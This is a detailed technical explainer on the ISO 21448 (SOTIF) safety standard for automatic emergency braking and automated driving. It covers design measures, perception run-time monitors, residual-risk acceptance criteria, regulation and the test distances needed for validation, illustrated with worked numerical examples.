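The word "misuse" arguably blames drivers for a predictable effect of the design. A Level 2 system takes over steering and speed and leaves the driver to watch for rare errors, a task people do badly over long periods. Safety researchers cited by Vezess warn that drivers pay less attention as systems do more, and doubt that someone can take back control instantly after a long period of passive supervision.

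UNECE accepts much of this reasoning. In the introduction to Regulation 171, it states that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. It also states that responsibility remains with the driver, and it relies on the driver to compensate where a system cannot follow every country's traffic rules.

If drivers pay less attention as a system's errors become rarer, better perception can lead to more uncorrected errors. In an invented example, a system makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours and drivers fail to correct one error in 100, which gives one uncorrected error every 100,000 hours. Developers then cut the error rate to a fifth, but drivers now miss one error in ten. An uncorrected error then occurs every 50,000 hours, twice as often as before. An engineer who assumed that drivers would stay equally attentive would have predicted a fivefold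 improvement.

ISO defines misuse only by reference to what the manufacturer intended, without assigning blame. The 2022 definition of a functional insufficiency also includes an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse. If a car lets its driver sleep, the developer must treat this as a shortcoming of the car, estimate the risk and reduce it if necessary, for example by detecting when the driver's hands are off the wheel.

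That is a good answer to who has to do the engineering, but it does not settle who is responsible after a crash. The NTSB found fault with both the operator and Uber after the Tempe crash. In August 2025, a US jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal 2019 crash in Florida, and the rest to the driver, who had been using Autopilot and was reaching for a phone he had dropped.

The developer's duty can also be fairly weak in practice. In 2019, ISO listed a better user manual among the measures against misuse, alongside monitoring and warnings, without ranking them. A manual does little for drivers who do not read it, and UNECE concedes that approval authorities cannot guarantee that drivers read or understand such material.

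Controllability ratings depend heavily on what kind of driver the engineers assume. If they assume the attentive driver described in the manual, many perception errors will seem controllable, and indirect misuse will seem like an exception to handle separately. ISO 21448 allows them to consider a delayed or missing reaction instead. They could measure how often and for how long drivers look away during ordinary use, and include those figures in the risk estimate.

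## Design changes that reduce the risk

When their analysis shows too much risk, developers can make design changes under Clause 8, such as adding a warning for inattentive drivers. In 2019, ISO grouped these changes into improving the system, restricting the function, handing authority to the driver and reducing misuse, and in 2022 it gave each group its own subclause. The worked examples in this section are from the 2019 text.

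### Improving the element

Developers can reduce the insufficiency itself by retraining the detector, rewriting a decision algorithm, or moving or replacing a sensor. This addresses the first step in the causal chain without reducing the functionality available to the driver, but it requires development time and repeated testing.

A design change can also create a new problem. Engineers could raise the speed above which ISO's example algorithm rejects the skateboarder. But that limit presumably exists to discard errors, such as a "pedestrian" that jumps from one shadow to the next, and raising it would let more of them through.

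### Missed objects and false alarms

The AEB system in ISO's calculation example brakes when the probability that an object exists and the probability of hitting it are both above set thresholds, and the time to collision is below a third threshold. Changing a threshold takes almost no work, but a change that reduces unnecessary braking also makes the system miss more real obstacles, and vice versa. The invented numbers below are for a fleet that passes 10 million harmless objects and meets 1,000 obstacles that require emergency braking.

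| Threshold for existence | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 200 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 removes 98% of the false alarms but makes the AEB miss nearly seven times as many obstacles. The right setting depends partly on who else can prevent the harm. A high threshold makes sense for AEB because an attentive driver may brake for an obstacle that the system misses, while the driver behind has no reason to expect false braking. A Level 4 vehicle has no driver to catch a miss, so it would probably need a lower threshold.

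The system could also wait for more images before it brakes. This reduces false alarms, but at 80 km/h the car travels more than 2 metres in every tenth of a second.

### Adding diverse sensing

A second sensor that works on a different principle can reduce both missed and false detections, depending on how engineers combine the two sensors' outputs. The first detector's insufficiency remains, but the second sensor can prevent a wrong output from determining what the car does.

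In the skateboarder example, a separate collision mitigation system brakes for the person whom the first algorithm rejected. ISO specifies that this system's sensing and processing are independent of that algorithm. The car brakes if either system detects a danger, which reduces misses.

To avoid braking for a picture of a child painted on the road, the car follows the opposite rule and brakes only if a second source confirms the object. ISO suggests radar or an analysis of optical flow, the way points move across the image as the car approaches. In the image, a flat picture moves with the road surface, unlike a standing child. This rule reduces false alarms, but the car could fail to brake for a real child who returns only a weak radar echo.

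In the invented example, two independent sensors, each set to a threshold of 0.5, would give these results:

| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 1 | 20,000 |
| Brake only if both do | 59 | 10 |

Requiring both sensors to agree is better on both measures than raising one sensor's threshold to 0.9, but every car then needs a second sensor and there is more software to test. The figures depend heavily on the two sensors' errors being independent.

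### Restricting the function

Developers can keep the function from operating where the triggering condition occurs. ISO gives the example of an automated parking system in a car whose boot is open with a large item sticking out, which could hit something as the car parks. Developers can let the system park only when the boot is closed. This restriction is reliable because a switch can detect an open boot.

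Restrictions that depend on perception are harder to enforce because the car has to recognise when its perception is poor. ISO suggests reducing lane keeping when the sensors cannot clearly detect the lane, and letting a car continue with restricted authority on radar and other sensors when the afternoon sun dazzles its camera. A detector that reports a wrong lane with high confidence would not trigger the first restriction.

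Restricting a function makes it less available. Switching off automatic emergency braking (AEB) in low sun prevents false braking, but also removes the protection when drivers themselves see badly. ISO 21448 therefore lists less drastic options, such as keeping the function at reduced performance or ending it gradually.

### Handing authority to the driver

A lane keeping system uses a camera to detect lane markings and steers the car back when it gets too close to the edge of its lane. Markings that cross, for instance before a construction zone, can make the system steer towards oncoming traffic. In ISO's example, the driver may have come to rely on the system and let go of the wheel, and cannot take over in time.

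In the example, the developers add capacitive sensors to detect whether drivers are holding the wheel, and a warning for when they are not. The system still misreads crossing markings as often as before, but the driver is more likely to be able to correct the steering. ISO suggests studies with test subjects, for example in a driving simulator, to show that drivers can do so. In a long test drive, the sensors wrongly detect hands only after someone has deliberately altered the wheel, which ISO counts as abuse. ISO then accepts the remaining risk, although hands on the wheel do not guarantee attention.

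Handing control to the driver has its own risk, and ISO 21448 requires the transition to be controllable. If a snowstorm blocks every sensor, the car can prompt the driver to take over, but the driver has to be ready and able to see the road. Automatic emergency braking cannot use this measure because the system acts too shortly before a collision.

### Limiting the effect of a wrong action

ISO's automatic emergency braking (AEB) example uses a radar that can mistake a manhole cover, a tunnel or a drinks can for an obstacle. The developers limit how hard and how long the AEB may brake. A false detection still causes braking, but a collision becomes less likely and less severe.

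In an annex's example, the AEB may brake at up to 0.9 g, and its deceleration may increase at no more than 15 m/s³. The safety goal is to avoid unintended braking that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds. These limits imply that a car braking as hard as allowed would lose about 3 km/h in 340 milliseconds and about 22 km/h in a full second, so ending a false alarm early greatly reduces the speed lost.

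The same limits apply in a real emergency, because the system cannot distinguish a false alarm from a correct one. ISO's example also caps the speed reduction at 50 km/h, so automatic emergency braking (AEB) alone can slow a car travelling at 80 km/h only to 30 km/h.

In later tests, the developers eliminate every known case of unwanted braking except braking for a moving drinks can. They accept this case because they assume a can rarely moves in front of a car. ISO gives no figure for how often this happens, and a developer would need one to compare the risk with an acceptance criterion. The reasoning is still stronger for a moving can than for a manhole cover, which stays in place.

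### Uncertainty estimates

Developers can also try to recognise a learned detector's errors while the car is driving. If the detector outputs an uncertainty estimate with each detection, the planner can slow the car or wait for confirmation before acting on a doubtful object.

One method is to run several separately trained networks and measure how much they disagree. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) does this for stop signs and calls the spread of the networks' predictions a "heuristic surrogate" for their unknown uncertainty. Disagreement is a useful warning sign, but it does not measure the probability of error.

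Running several networks also takes computing power. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) presents a way to estimate uncertainty with less computation in DETR detectors, a family of object detection networks. The method performs about as well as MC-Dropout, which runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off. Combining the two methods outperforms a set of separate networks on some metrics and takes much less computation.

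Uncertainty estimates are less useful for missed objects, because when the detector reports nothing at a location, there is usually no detection there to label as uncertain.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

Most detectors learn to recognize a fixed list of classes and to treat everything else as background. Several methods try to flag objects outside the list, but many only score boxes that the detector has already drawn.

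*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa et al., 2025) tested methods for identifying unknown objects on detectors trained with BDD100K, a set of driving images. The methods identified only about 3% to 9% of the unknown objects, depending on the type of method. Earlier evaluations missed this weakness because they measured how well a method separated wrong boxes from correct ones, which left out any object the detector had not boxed. In one of the older test sets, a detector drew no boxes in 59% of the images. The new test images were general photographs, not road scenes, so the percentages may differ on the road.

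Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, trained a detector to draw the missing boxes. They used an image generator to insert animals, household items and other unusual objects into street scenes, and taught the detector to report them as an additional class. They then compared it with VOS, an older method, on a set of real road obstacles called LostAndFound:

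| | VOS | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles found | 334 (17%) | 1,245 (65%) |
| Obstacles missed | 1,594 | 683 |
| False detections | 921 | 2,565 |

This is a large improvement, but the new method still missed a third of the obstacles, and about two in three of its detections were false, so a car that braked for all of them would often brake unnecessarily. The additional class also lowered average precision on known objects by about 2 percentage points, and by 3.5 points for bicycles, so a change that helps a car detect lost cargo could make it slightly worse at detecting cyclists. Ilyas and colleagues found that the losses were concentrated in classes that were already rare in the training data and that the image generator had partly replaced.

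### Run-time monitors

A run-time monitor checks the detector during driving and can restrict the function when it finds a problem. It is meant to keep perception errors from causing hazardous behaviour. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) built a monitor for a lidar detector. It examines the detector's internal signals over four successive frames (1.5 seconds) and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a corridor up to 50 metres ahead.

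They tested it on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving data. The detector had missed at least one object in 918 of these frames. The more of these frames the monitor had to catch, the more good frames it flagged by mistake:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor flags | Good frames that it flags by mistake |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% |
| 80% | 50.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% |
| 95% | 75.9% |

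At the 80% setting, the monitor would flag about 730 frames with a miss and about 2,560 without one. A flag raises the probability of a miss only from 15% to 22%, and a car that slowed down at every flag would slow down in more than half of all frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a supporting signal, not a safety mechanism on its own. Some of the misses may also be harmless, since a detection more than 3 metres out of place counts as a miss. The monitor also does not identify which object is missing.

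Given one frame in which the detector missed an object and one in which it did not, the monitor ranked the frame with the miss as more suspicious about 70% of the time. A simple check for low detector confidence did so only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. This is probably because the detector misses more objects in crowded scenes, where it is also likely to find at least one object with high confidence.

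*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better figures for a monitor called FAME, which checks the perception output against explicit rules. For example, it raises an alarm if a nearby pedestrian disappears from the output without leaving the monitored area. FAME caught 29 of 31 perception failures in 100 difficult scenarios and gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. Because these samples are small, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 99%, and up to 3.6% of ordinary scenarios could produce a false alarm. The rule about disappearing pedestrians works only if the detector had already registered the pedestrian.

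The paper attributes a missed failure to a "specification gap, not a monitor failure". This distinction matters little for SOTIF, because a gap in the monitor's specification is also a functional insufficiency.

A car also needs a safe way to respond when a monitor raises an alarm. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design that compares different perception models, flags unfamiliar scenes and is intended to switch the car to a simpler fallback system. The initial evaluation was qualitative. It tested each monitor separately and did not validate the switch to the fallback system.

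### Errors that sensors and networks share

Redundant sensors help much less if they fail on the same inputs. In ISO's snowstorm example, all the sensors are blinded at once, and spray from a snowplough can suddenly blind several. In the painted-child example, radar is a more independent check than optical flow, because optical flow uses the same camera as the detector, so both fail in low sun.

Networks can share errors even when their hardware is separate. If engineers train five networks on the same images, and none of the images shows a person in a yellow raincoat, all five may overlook such a person. Their agreement would then produce a low uncertainty estimate. A monitor that compares different models has the same weakness. Ilyas and colleagues similarly note that methods that only score the detector's existing boxes miss the objects that the detector misses.

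Suppose 10% of each sensor's errors in the invented example come from conditions that affect both. If the car brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle, it misses nearly four of the 1,000 obstacles instead of one. If it brakes only when both report one, it has about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10. Engineers cannot calculate this overlap from the sensors' individual error rates, so they have to test both on the same inputs and count how often they fail together.

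## Acceptance criteria for residual risk

Even with a second sensor and a run-time monitor, an AEB system will sometimes brake unnecessarily. Under Clause 6, its developers must decide how often this may happen and justify their answer. ISO 21448 sets no single limit for all functions. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it lists four rationales developers may use to set a limit and permits others. Developers must also consider relevant laws and regulations.

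### Four rationales for one AEB system

The four rationales can lead to different verdicts on the same system. Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars whose AEB brakes falsely once every 2 million km. If each car travels 200,000 km in its lifetime, the fleet will brake falsely 100,000 times. If one in 50 of these events causes a rear-end collision and one in 1,000 of those collisions is fatal, the fleet will cause 2,000 collisions and two deaths.

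Under the ALARP principle, developers reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In 2019, ISO described this as weighing the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it further. Suppose a second sensor would cost €40 per car and prevent 90% of the false braking. For a million cars, the manufacturer would spend €40 million to prevent 1,800 collisions, or about €22,000 for each. In British safety law, where the principle originated, a company can reject a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove, so a regulator might well expect the manufacturer to fit this sensor. The sacrifice can also be in safety, since raising the detection threshold to reduce false braking would make the system miss more obstacles.

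Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the lowest death rate of any age group. The European railway standard EN 50126 gives this as two deaths per 10,000 people a year, for children aged 5 to 15. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or one death per 100,000 people a year. If everyone drives 20,000 km a year alone in a car with such a system, the limit is one death every 2 billion km. On the assumptions above, the AEB could brake falsely every 40,000 km and meet this limit. Each driver would then have a needless emergency stop every two years, which few would tolerate. A limit on deaths alone does not suit this hazard, which mostly causes dents and minor injuries.

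Under positive risk balance, the system must prevent more harm than it causes. If this AEB prevents 40,000 collisions over the life of the fleet, it would still pass if it braked falsely ten times as often. A system with rather poor perception can therefore meet this criterion if its function is very useful.

GAMAB and GAME, French abbreviations for "globally at least as good" and "globally at least equivalent", refer to the principle that a new system's residual risk must not be significantly higher than that of existing systems with comparable functions and hazards. If a manufacturer's previous AEB braked falsely once every 3 million km, a new one that does so more often is worse on this hazard. It could still pass overall, because in 2019 ISO allowed developers to offset a higher risk from one hazard with a lower risk from another. ISO based the test targets in its lane keeping and AEB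 examples on GAMAB.

The manufacturer in this example could therefore release the car under MEM or positive risk balance, but might have to improve it under ALARP or GAMAB. It has to justify which rationale it uses, but that choice largely determines the result. Betschinske and colleagues know of only one alternative to these four rationales, called Effectively No Fleet Incidents. If that means less than one expected incident in the whole fleet, this AEB could brake falsely no more than once in 200 billion km.

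### The rear-end benchmark

In the AEB example in Annex C, as Betschinske and colleagues explain, the system must not brake falsely more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between such collisions is

B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. ISO suggests using a high estimate of M and a low estimate of A, which makes the distance longer and the criterion stricter.

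Developers can then apply two factors. A safety factor κ₁, greater than 1, makes the criterion stricter than the human benchmark. A second factor, κ₂, less than 1, corrects for collisions that happened after a driver braked for a good reason. Those collisions are a poor comparison for needless braking, and removing them lowers the tolerable rate. If κ₂ is the share of collisions that remains, the vehicle must travel an average distance of κ₁B/κ₂ between false brakings by the AEB.

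The figures for M and A below come from US government statistics for 2019, the last year before the pandemic changed traffic patterns. The two factors are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| M | 5.25 trillion km | all motor vehicles on US roads |
| A | 2.2 million | collisions reported to the police, estimated by NHTSA from a sample |
| B | 2.4 million km | M/A |
| κ₁ | 2 | assumed |
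| κ₂ | 0.5 | assumed |
| Distance between false brakings | 9.5 million km | κ₁B/κ₂ |

The required distance depends heavily on κ₂, which is hard to find in accident statistics. A value of one half is probably too high, because most drivers who are hit from behind had slowed down or stopped for a good reason. If only a tenth of the collisions followed needless braking, the required distance would be 48 million km. Betschinske and colleagues mention simulations as one way to estimate κ₂.

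The collision count is also incomplete, because drivers do not report many minor collisions to the police. This undercount makes the criterion stricter, in line with ISO's advice to use a low estimate of A.

The calculation is strict because it treats every false braking as a collision. If only one in 50 leads to a collision, as in the earlier example, the AEB could brake falsely once every 190,000 km and cause no more collisions than the table allows. ISO's annex lets developers make this adjustment by estimating exposure, controllability and severity. In the annex's 2019 version, ISO had developers simulate one car following another, with realistic distributions of following distances and reaction times, to find the share of false brakings that end in a collision at each speed.

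The calculation also assumes that AEB can prevent every rear-end collision, which is lenient. Betschinske and colleagues interpret the example as a positive risk balance, in which an AEB may cause no more collisions than it could prevent. But if AEB in every US car prevented half of the 2.2 million rear-end collisions and caused 2.2 million new ones, the total would rise to 3.3 million. The developers would have to halve the permitted rate to break even, which would use up the safety factor of 2 in the table. Betschinske and colleagues suggest a separate factor for collisions that AEB cannot prevent.

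ISO justified the benchmark in 2019 by saying that the public accepts any rate below the existing one. This is debatable, since people put up with rear-end collisions partly because they believe they can avoid them by driving carefully, and a driver has no such control over a car that brakes by itself. ISO also noted that a developer who has met the target must still decide separately whether to act when a false alarm occurs in a customer's car.

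The criterion covers a single hazardous behaviour. If the car can also steer out of its lane or fail to brake, each of these behaviours adds to the total risk. A car that only just matched human drivers on each of ten hazards could be much more dangerous than one that matched them overall.

### Which drivers, crashes and roads

An average driver is a fairly low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful driver is a better model but is harder to measure. Police can record that a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody records how many kilometres sober and attentive drivers travel, so their crash rate has to be estimated.

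Counting only fatal crashes instead of all crashes changes the benchmark by almost three orders of magnitude. About 2,300 of the US rear-end collisions in 2019 were fatal, or one every 2.3 billion km. People most want to prevent fatal crashes, but these are too rare for a developer to compare rates before release. Minor collisions are frequent enough to count, but many happen in slow traffic, whereas an AEB that misreads highway signs brakes at high speed. Such a system could therefore match the overall collision rate and still cause more serious injuries. In 2019, ISO reduced this problem by calculating a separate benchmark for each range of speed limits.

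The type of road matters for the same reason. In an invented example, human drivers have 0.2 crashes per million km on highways and 2 in cities, and drive equal distances on both, so their average is 1.1. An automated system that works only on highways and has 0.6 crashes per million km is well below that average, but it crashes three times as often as human drivers do on highways.

A like-for-like comparison requires local collision data, which may be unreliable. The UK government's consultation on self-driving vehicles in Great Britain, *Automated vehicles* (2026), acknowledges that some police forces have had problems recording collisions. The government expects these problems to have little effect on national trends but says local comparisons are less reliable.

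Collision statistics also go out of date. Rear-end collisions should become less common as more cars have AEB, so a developer who uses figures from 2019 will be judging the system against more dangerous roads than those it will drive on.

### The dispute over positive risk balance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concluded in 2017 that authorities should license automated systems only if the systems are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. This requirement is widely accepted, but people disagree about whether it is sufficient.

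Koopman, in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), argues that it is not, partly because a better average can hide a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. These invented figures show how this can happen:

| Deaths per 10 billion km | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 40 | 20 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 50 | 35 |

Total deaths could fall by 30% while 50% more pedestrians and cyclists are killed, with most of the benefit going to people inside the vehicles. Learned perception makes this shift in risk plausible because a detector's errors can be concentrated on one group. A detector that misses people in yellow clothing, like the one Koopman's team tested, would put construction workers at particular risk. Automatic emergency braking can also shift risk from people in the car and ahead of it to those behind, who may be on motorcycles.

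A second objection, argued by Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen, is that an automated vehicle should owe other road users the same duty of care as a human driver. A court would not excuse a driver for running a red light just because he had driven safely for 20 years. On this view, a manufacturer should not be able to excuse a negligent manoeuvre by pointing to its fleet's average safety record.

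The main reply is that delaying automated vehicles also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, RAND, 2017) models introducing them when they are 10% safer than the average human driver and compares this with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Earlier introduction saved more lives in most scenarios. The model counts total deaths, so it cannot be used to answer an objection about who dies. Its results also depend on assumptions about how fast the vehicles spread and improve.

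Another reply is that no system can be better for every group. Anyone who compares enough groups will find one that seems worse off, if only by chance. In the table, a fleet exactly as dangerous to pedestrians and cyclists as human drivers would record 15 or more deaths about one time in 12, even after 10 billion km. Developers could not detect such a shift before release from deaths alone, but they can test whether the detector misses some groups of pedestrians more often than others, which requires far less data.

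A developer can require a positive risk balance overall and also set separate limits for pedestrians or for particular hazards, so the two sides are closer than they may seem. ISO's 2019 rule against scenarios that are systematically hazardous for one vehicle is a limit of this kind. But ISO's version of GAMAB allowed trade-offs between hazards without any condition about who bears the risk. Limits for particular groups would add that condition, and the objection about who dies seems strong enough to require them.

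### What regulators require

Regulators have begun to set a level of safety for driverless vehicles in law. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that members adopted identical texts under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, countries that apply the rules recognise each other's approvals. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition.

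The rules are not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected them to take effect in about a month, but the official notification from the United Nations (2026) gives a longer timetable. Draft Regulation 185, the text under the 1958 agreement, counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it would take effect around 30 January 2027.

The January 2026 draft required a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A good comparison with human drivers would therefore not excuse a specific unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), places the safety case at the centre of the requirements.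 The manufacturer uses the safety case to argue that the residual risk is below an unreasonable level, and authorities can ask for audits or additional tests. Much will depend on how authorities interpret "unreasonable" and "careful". Meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs show that the working party was still revising its guidance on interpretation in September 2026.

The European Union has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of carefully driven vehicles and the state of the art. The European Commission gives an indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation, or one per 500 million km at an average of 50 km/h. This figure covers all causes together, so a manufacturer that uses it still has to divide it among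 the vehicle's hazardous behaviours. It does not cover injuries.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. The government published a draft Statement of Safety Principles on 17 June 2026 and accepted comments until 9 September. According to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026), the government plans to lay the final statement before Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

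The UK government set the draft standard at the level of careful and competent drivers and rejected a higher one. It argued that nobody has defined a higher standard, and that additional requirements would depart from the UN rules and delay the safety benefits. When an earlier government proposed the same level, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% against. Some wanted a higher standard, and others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

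The draft contains no numerical target. The government expects early deployments in Great Britain to be too small to produce statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after vehicles are on the road. Officials would instead assess how a vehicle drives, including whether it anticipates hazards and adapts to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for automated lane keeping, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Driving behaviour is easier to test than a crash rate, but a vehicle can drive well in front of an examiner and still have a detector that fails once in a million kilometres.

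The draft also addresses two of the disputes over benchmarks. Under Principle 6, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The word "disproportionate" seems to allow some increase, but the government does not say how much. Under Principle 10, vehicles should be compared with sober, attentive and law-abiding human drivers in similar places and circumstances. The *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) by ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft but asks for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

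None of these rules sets a limit on false AEB activations in an ordinary car. The UN rules do not cover assisted driving, and the British principles apply only to vehicles that drive themselves. An AEB developer therefore has to choose a benchmark and work out how far to drive to show that the system meets it.

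## Validation targets and the amount of testing they require

An AEB developer might accept one false braking per 10 million km, which is close to the limit calculated above from US collision statistics. A validation target turns this limit into a pass-or-fail test, such as driving a set distance without false braking. A test of 10 million km would be too short, because a car that brakes falsely once per 10 million km on average has a 37% chance of passing.

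### The stopping rule

Betschinske and colleagues set out the calculation in Annex C of the 2022 standard. It uses the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of each number of events when they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If m is the expected number of events over the test distance, then

P(at most k events) = e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!)

If the developers allow no events, k is 0 and the right-hand side is simply e^(−m). They then choose a significance level α, the highest chance they will accept that a car exactly at the limit passes by luck. With A for the accepted rate and τ for the test distance, m is Aτ, and setting e^(−Aτ) equal to α gives

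τ = −ln(α) / A

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3, so the car has to drive 30 million km without braking falsely. For 99% confidence it has to drive 46 million km.

A car that brakes falsely once every 20 million km, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of passing this test. Developers can improve its chances by allowing some events and driving farther. To allow one event, they solve e^(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05, which gives m = 4.74 and a distance of 47 million km.

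| Events allowed | Distance | Chance of passing: car at the limit | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47 million km | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63 million km | 5% | 39% | 97% |

Developers have to choose the number of allowed events before they start testing. If they allow none but extend the test to 47 million km after one event, a car at the limit passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If they restart from zero after every failure, that car has a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts. ISO warned in 2019 that extending a test after an early event may require more driving than restarting it. For example, if the car brakes falsely after 1 million km, restarting adds 30 million km, while extending the test to allow one event adds 46 million.

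The symbol α is easy to misread. In the formula above it means significance, but in ISO's version, τ = −ln(1 − α)/λ, it means confidence, and λ is the accepted rate. An engineer who puts ISO's α of 0.95 into the first formula gets about 510,000 km instead of 30 million. (The 2019 text also has the result the wrong way round, as an incident rate "greater than or equal to" λ.)

ISO 21448 does not require a particular confidence level. ISO noted in 2019 that the required test distance τ equals 1/λ at 63% confidence. In this example that is 10 million km, which a car exactly at the limit would often complete without an event. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence takes 4.6 times as much driving as the level ISO uses. They give that level as 67%, but a factor of 4.6 corresponds to 63%.

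How likely a passing car is to be safe enough depends on how safe the cars entering the test are, as well as on the test itself, so a test at 95% confidence need not make that chance 95%. If every car a company tests is slightly worse than the limit, nearly one in 20 will pass, and all of those will be too dangerous.

### Assumptions behind the distance

The test conditions have to match those that customers meet, because a car's rate of false braking varies with weather, roads and traffic. For example, a car might brake falsely only in snow, once every 500,000 km of snow driving. If customers do 5% of their driving in snow, the average is one event per 10 million km, exactly at the limit. A test fleet that does only 1% of its driving in snow would cover 300,000 km in snow during a 30 million km test. The car would then have a 55% chance of passing, compared with 5% if the fleet drove in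 snow as often as customers do.

Events also have to be independent. A fleet that drives the same 3,000 km of road 10,000 times covers 30 million km but meets only the signs along those 3,000 km. If one of those signs confuses the detector, the fleet may record hundreds of events. If none does, the fleet will record no such events however far it drives. Either way, the engineers learn little about signs elsewhere, and the formula overstates how much they have learned.

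The car has to stay the same throughout the test. Fifty test cars, each driving 100,000 km a year, would take six years to cover 30 million km, and few developers would leave a learned detector unchanged for that long.

### The 340-millisecond AEB example

An annex to ISO's 2019 specification contains a worked example for automatic emergency braking (AEB), with a separate target for each range of speed limits. In this example, an event is any braking by the AEB that lasts longer than 340 milliseconds when an attentive driver would see no need to brake.

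A rough calculation shows why the duration matters. If the driver behind copies the braking exactly but T seconds late, the gap between the cars shrinks by T times the speed lost. Within ISO's braking limits, a car loses about 3 km/h in 340 milliseconds, so the gap to a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds shrinks by a little over a metre. If the AEB cuts the car's speed by the full 50 km/h that ISO allows, the same gap shrinks by 21 metres. At 80 km/h, a driver who follows one second behind has a gap of only 22 metres.

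The car-following simulation mentioned above supplies the share of false brakings that end in a collision. This Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn following distances and reaction times. ISO's example gives a separate share for each starting speed and each difference in speed at impact.

The next step uses traffic statistics. For each speed band v, the target is

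D(v) = P(v) × Cₐ × N × K / A(v)

N is the number of cars in the country, K is the average distance each drives in a year, and A(v) is the yearly number of rear-end collisions in the band. P(v) is the share of false brakings that end in a collision, summed over all impact speeds. Cₐ is an assurance coefficient, which developers can use to lengthen the distance, for instance to allow for collisions after justified braking. The figures below are invented. They are for 50 million cars that each drive 12,000 km a year, with Cₐ set to 1.

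| | Up to 40 km/h | 41 to 80 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end collisions a year | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Distance per collision | 10 million km | 5 million km |
| False brakings that end in a collision | 0.5% | 4% |
| Target distance D | 50,000 km | 200,000 km |
| Distance for 95% confidence, no events | 150,000 km | 600,000 km |

Human drivers collide twice as often in the higher speed range, so the benchmark there allows a higher collision rate. The car still needs four times as much testing in that range because its false braking is much more likely to cause a collision.

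A test distance of D by itself gives only 63% confidence. ISO argued that the collision model can be conservative enough to need no further allowance, and that developers can otherwise add one through Cₐ. The formula contains one hidden safety margin, because it divides the distance driven on all roads, N × K, by the collisions in only one band, A(v). The quotient is therefore longer than the real distance between collisions in that band. If a fifth of all driving takes place in that band, the quotient is five times too long.

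ISO's sample test plan puts 60% of the driving below 40 km/h and 40% between 41 and 80 km/h, with none above 80 km/h because the AEB is inactive above that speed. Half of the driving is by day, 35% at night and 15% at dusk. Fog and snow each get 5%. (The weather shares add to 97%.) ISO says such a plan can follow real driving or favour conditions in which accidents are more likely. Favouring those conditions probably reveals more problems, but the observed rate no longer matches the rate customers would experience, so the stopping rule needs a correction.

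### From accepted harm to accepted behaviour

ISO's 2022 annex divides the step from false braking to harm into three probabilities. Betschinske and colleagues write the relation as

A = P(S|C) × P(C|E) × P(E|HB) × R

Here A is the accepted rate of harm and R is the accepted rate of the hazardous behaviour (HB), in this case false braking. E, C and S are the probabilities of exposure, lack of control and sufficient severity, each given that the step before it has happened. Engineers divide A by all three probabilities to get R.

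Suppose the developers accept one injury from false braking per 100 million km. Suppose also that another vehicle is close behind in one false braking out of five, that its driver cannot avoid a collision in one out of ten of those cases, and that one collision in ten injures somebody. One false braking in 500 then causes an injury, so the car may brake falsely once every 200,000 km. At 95% confidence, this reduces the required test distance from 300 million km to 600,000 km, which is practical for a car maker. But if a million customers each drive 20,000 km a year, they will experience about 100,000 false brakings in that time, and about 200 people will be injured.

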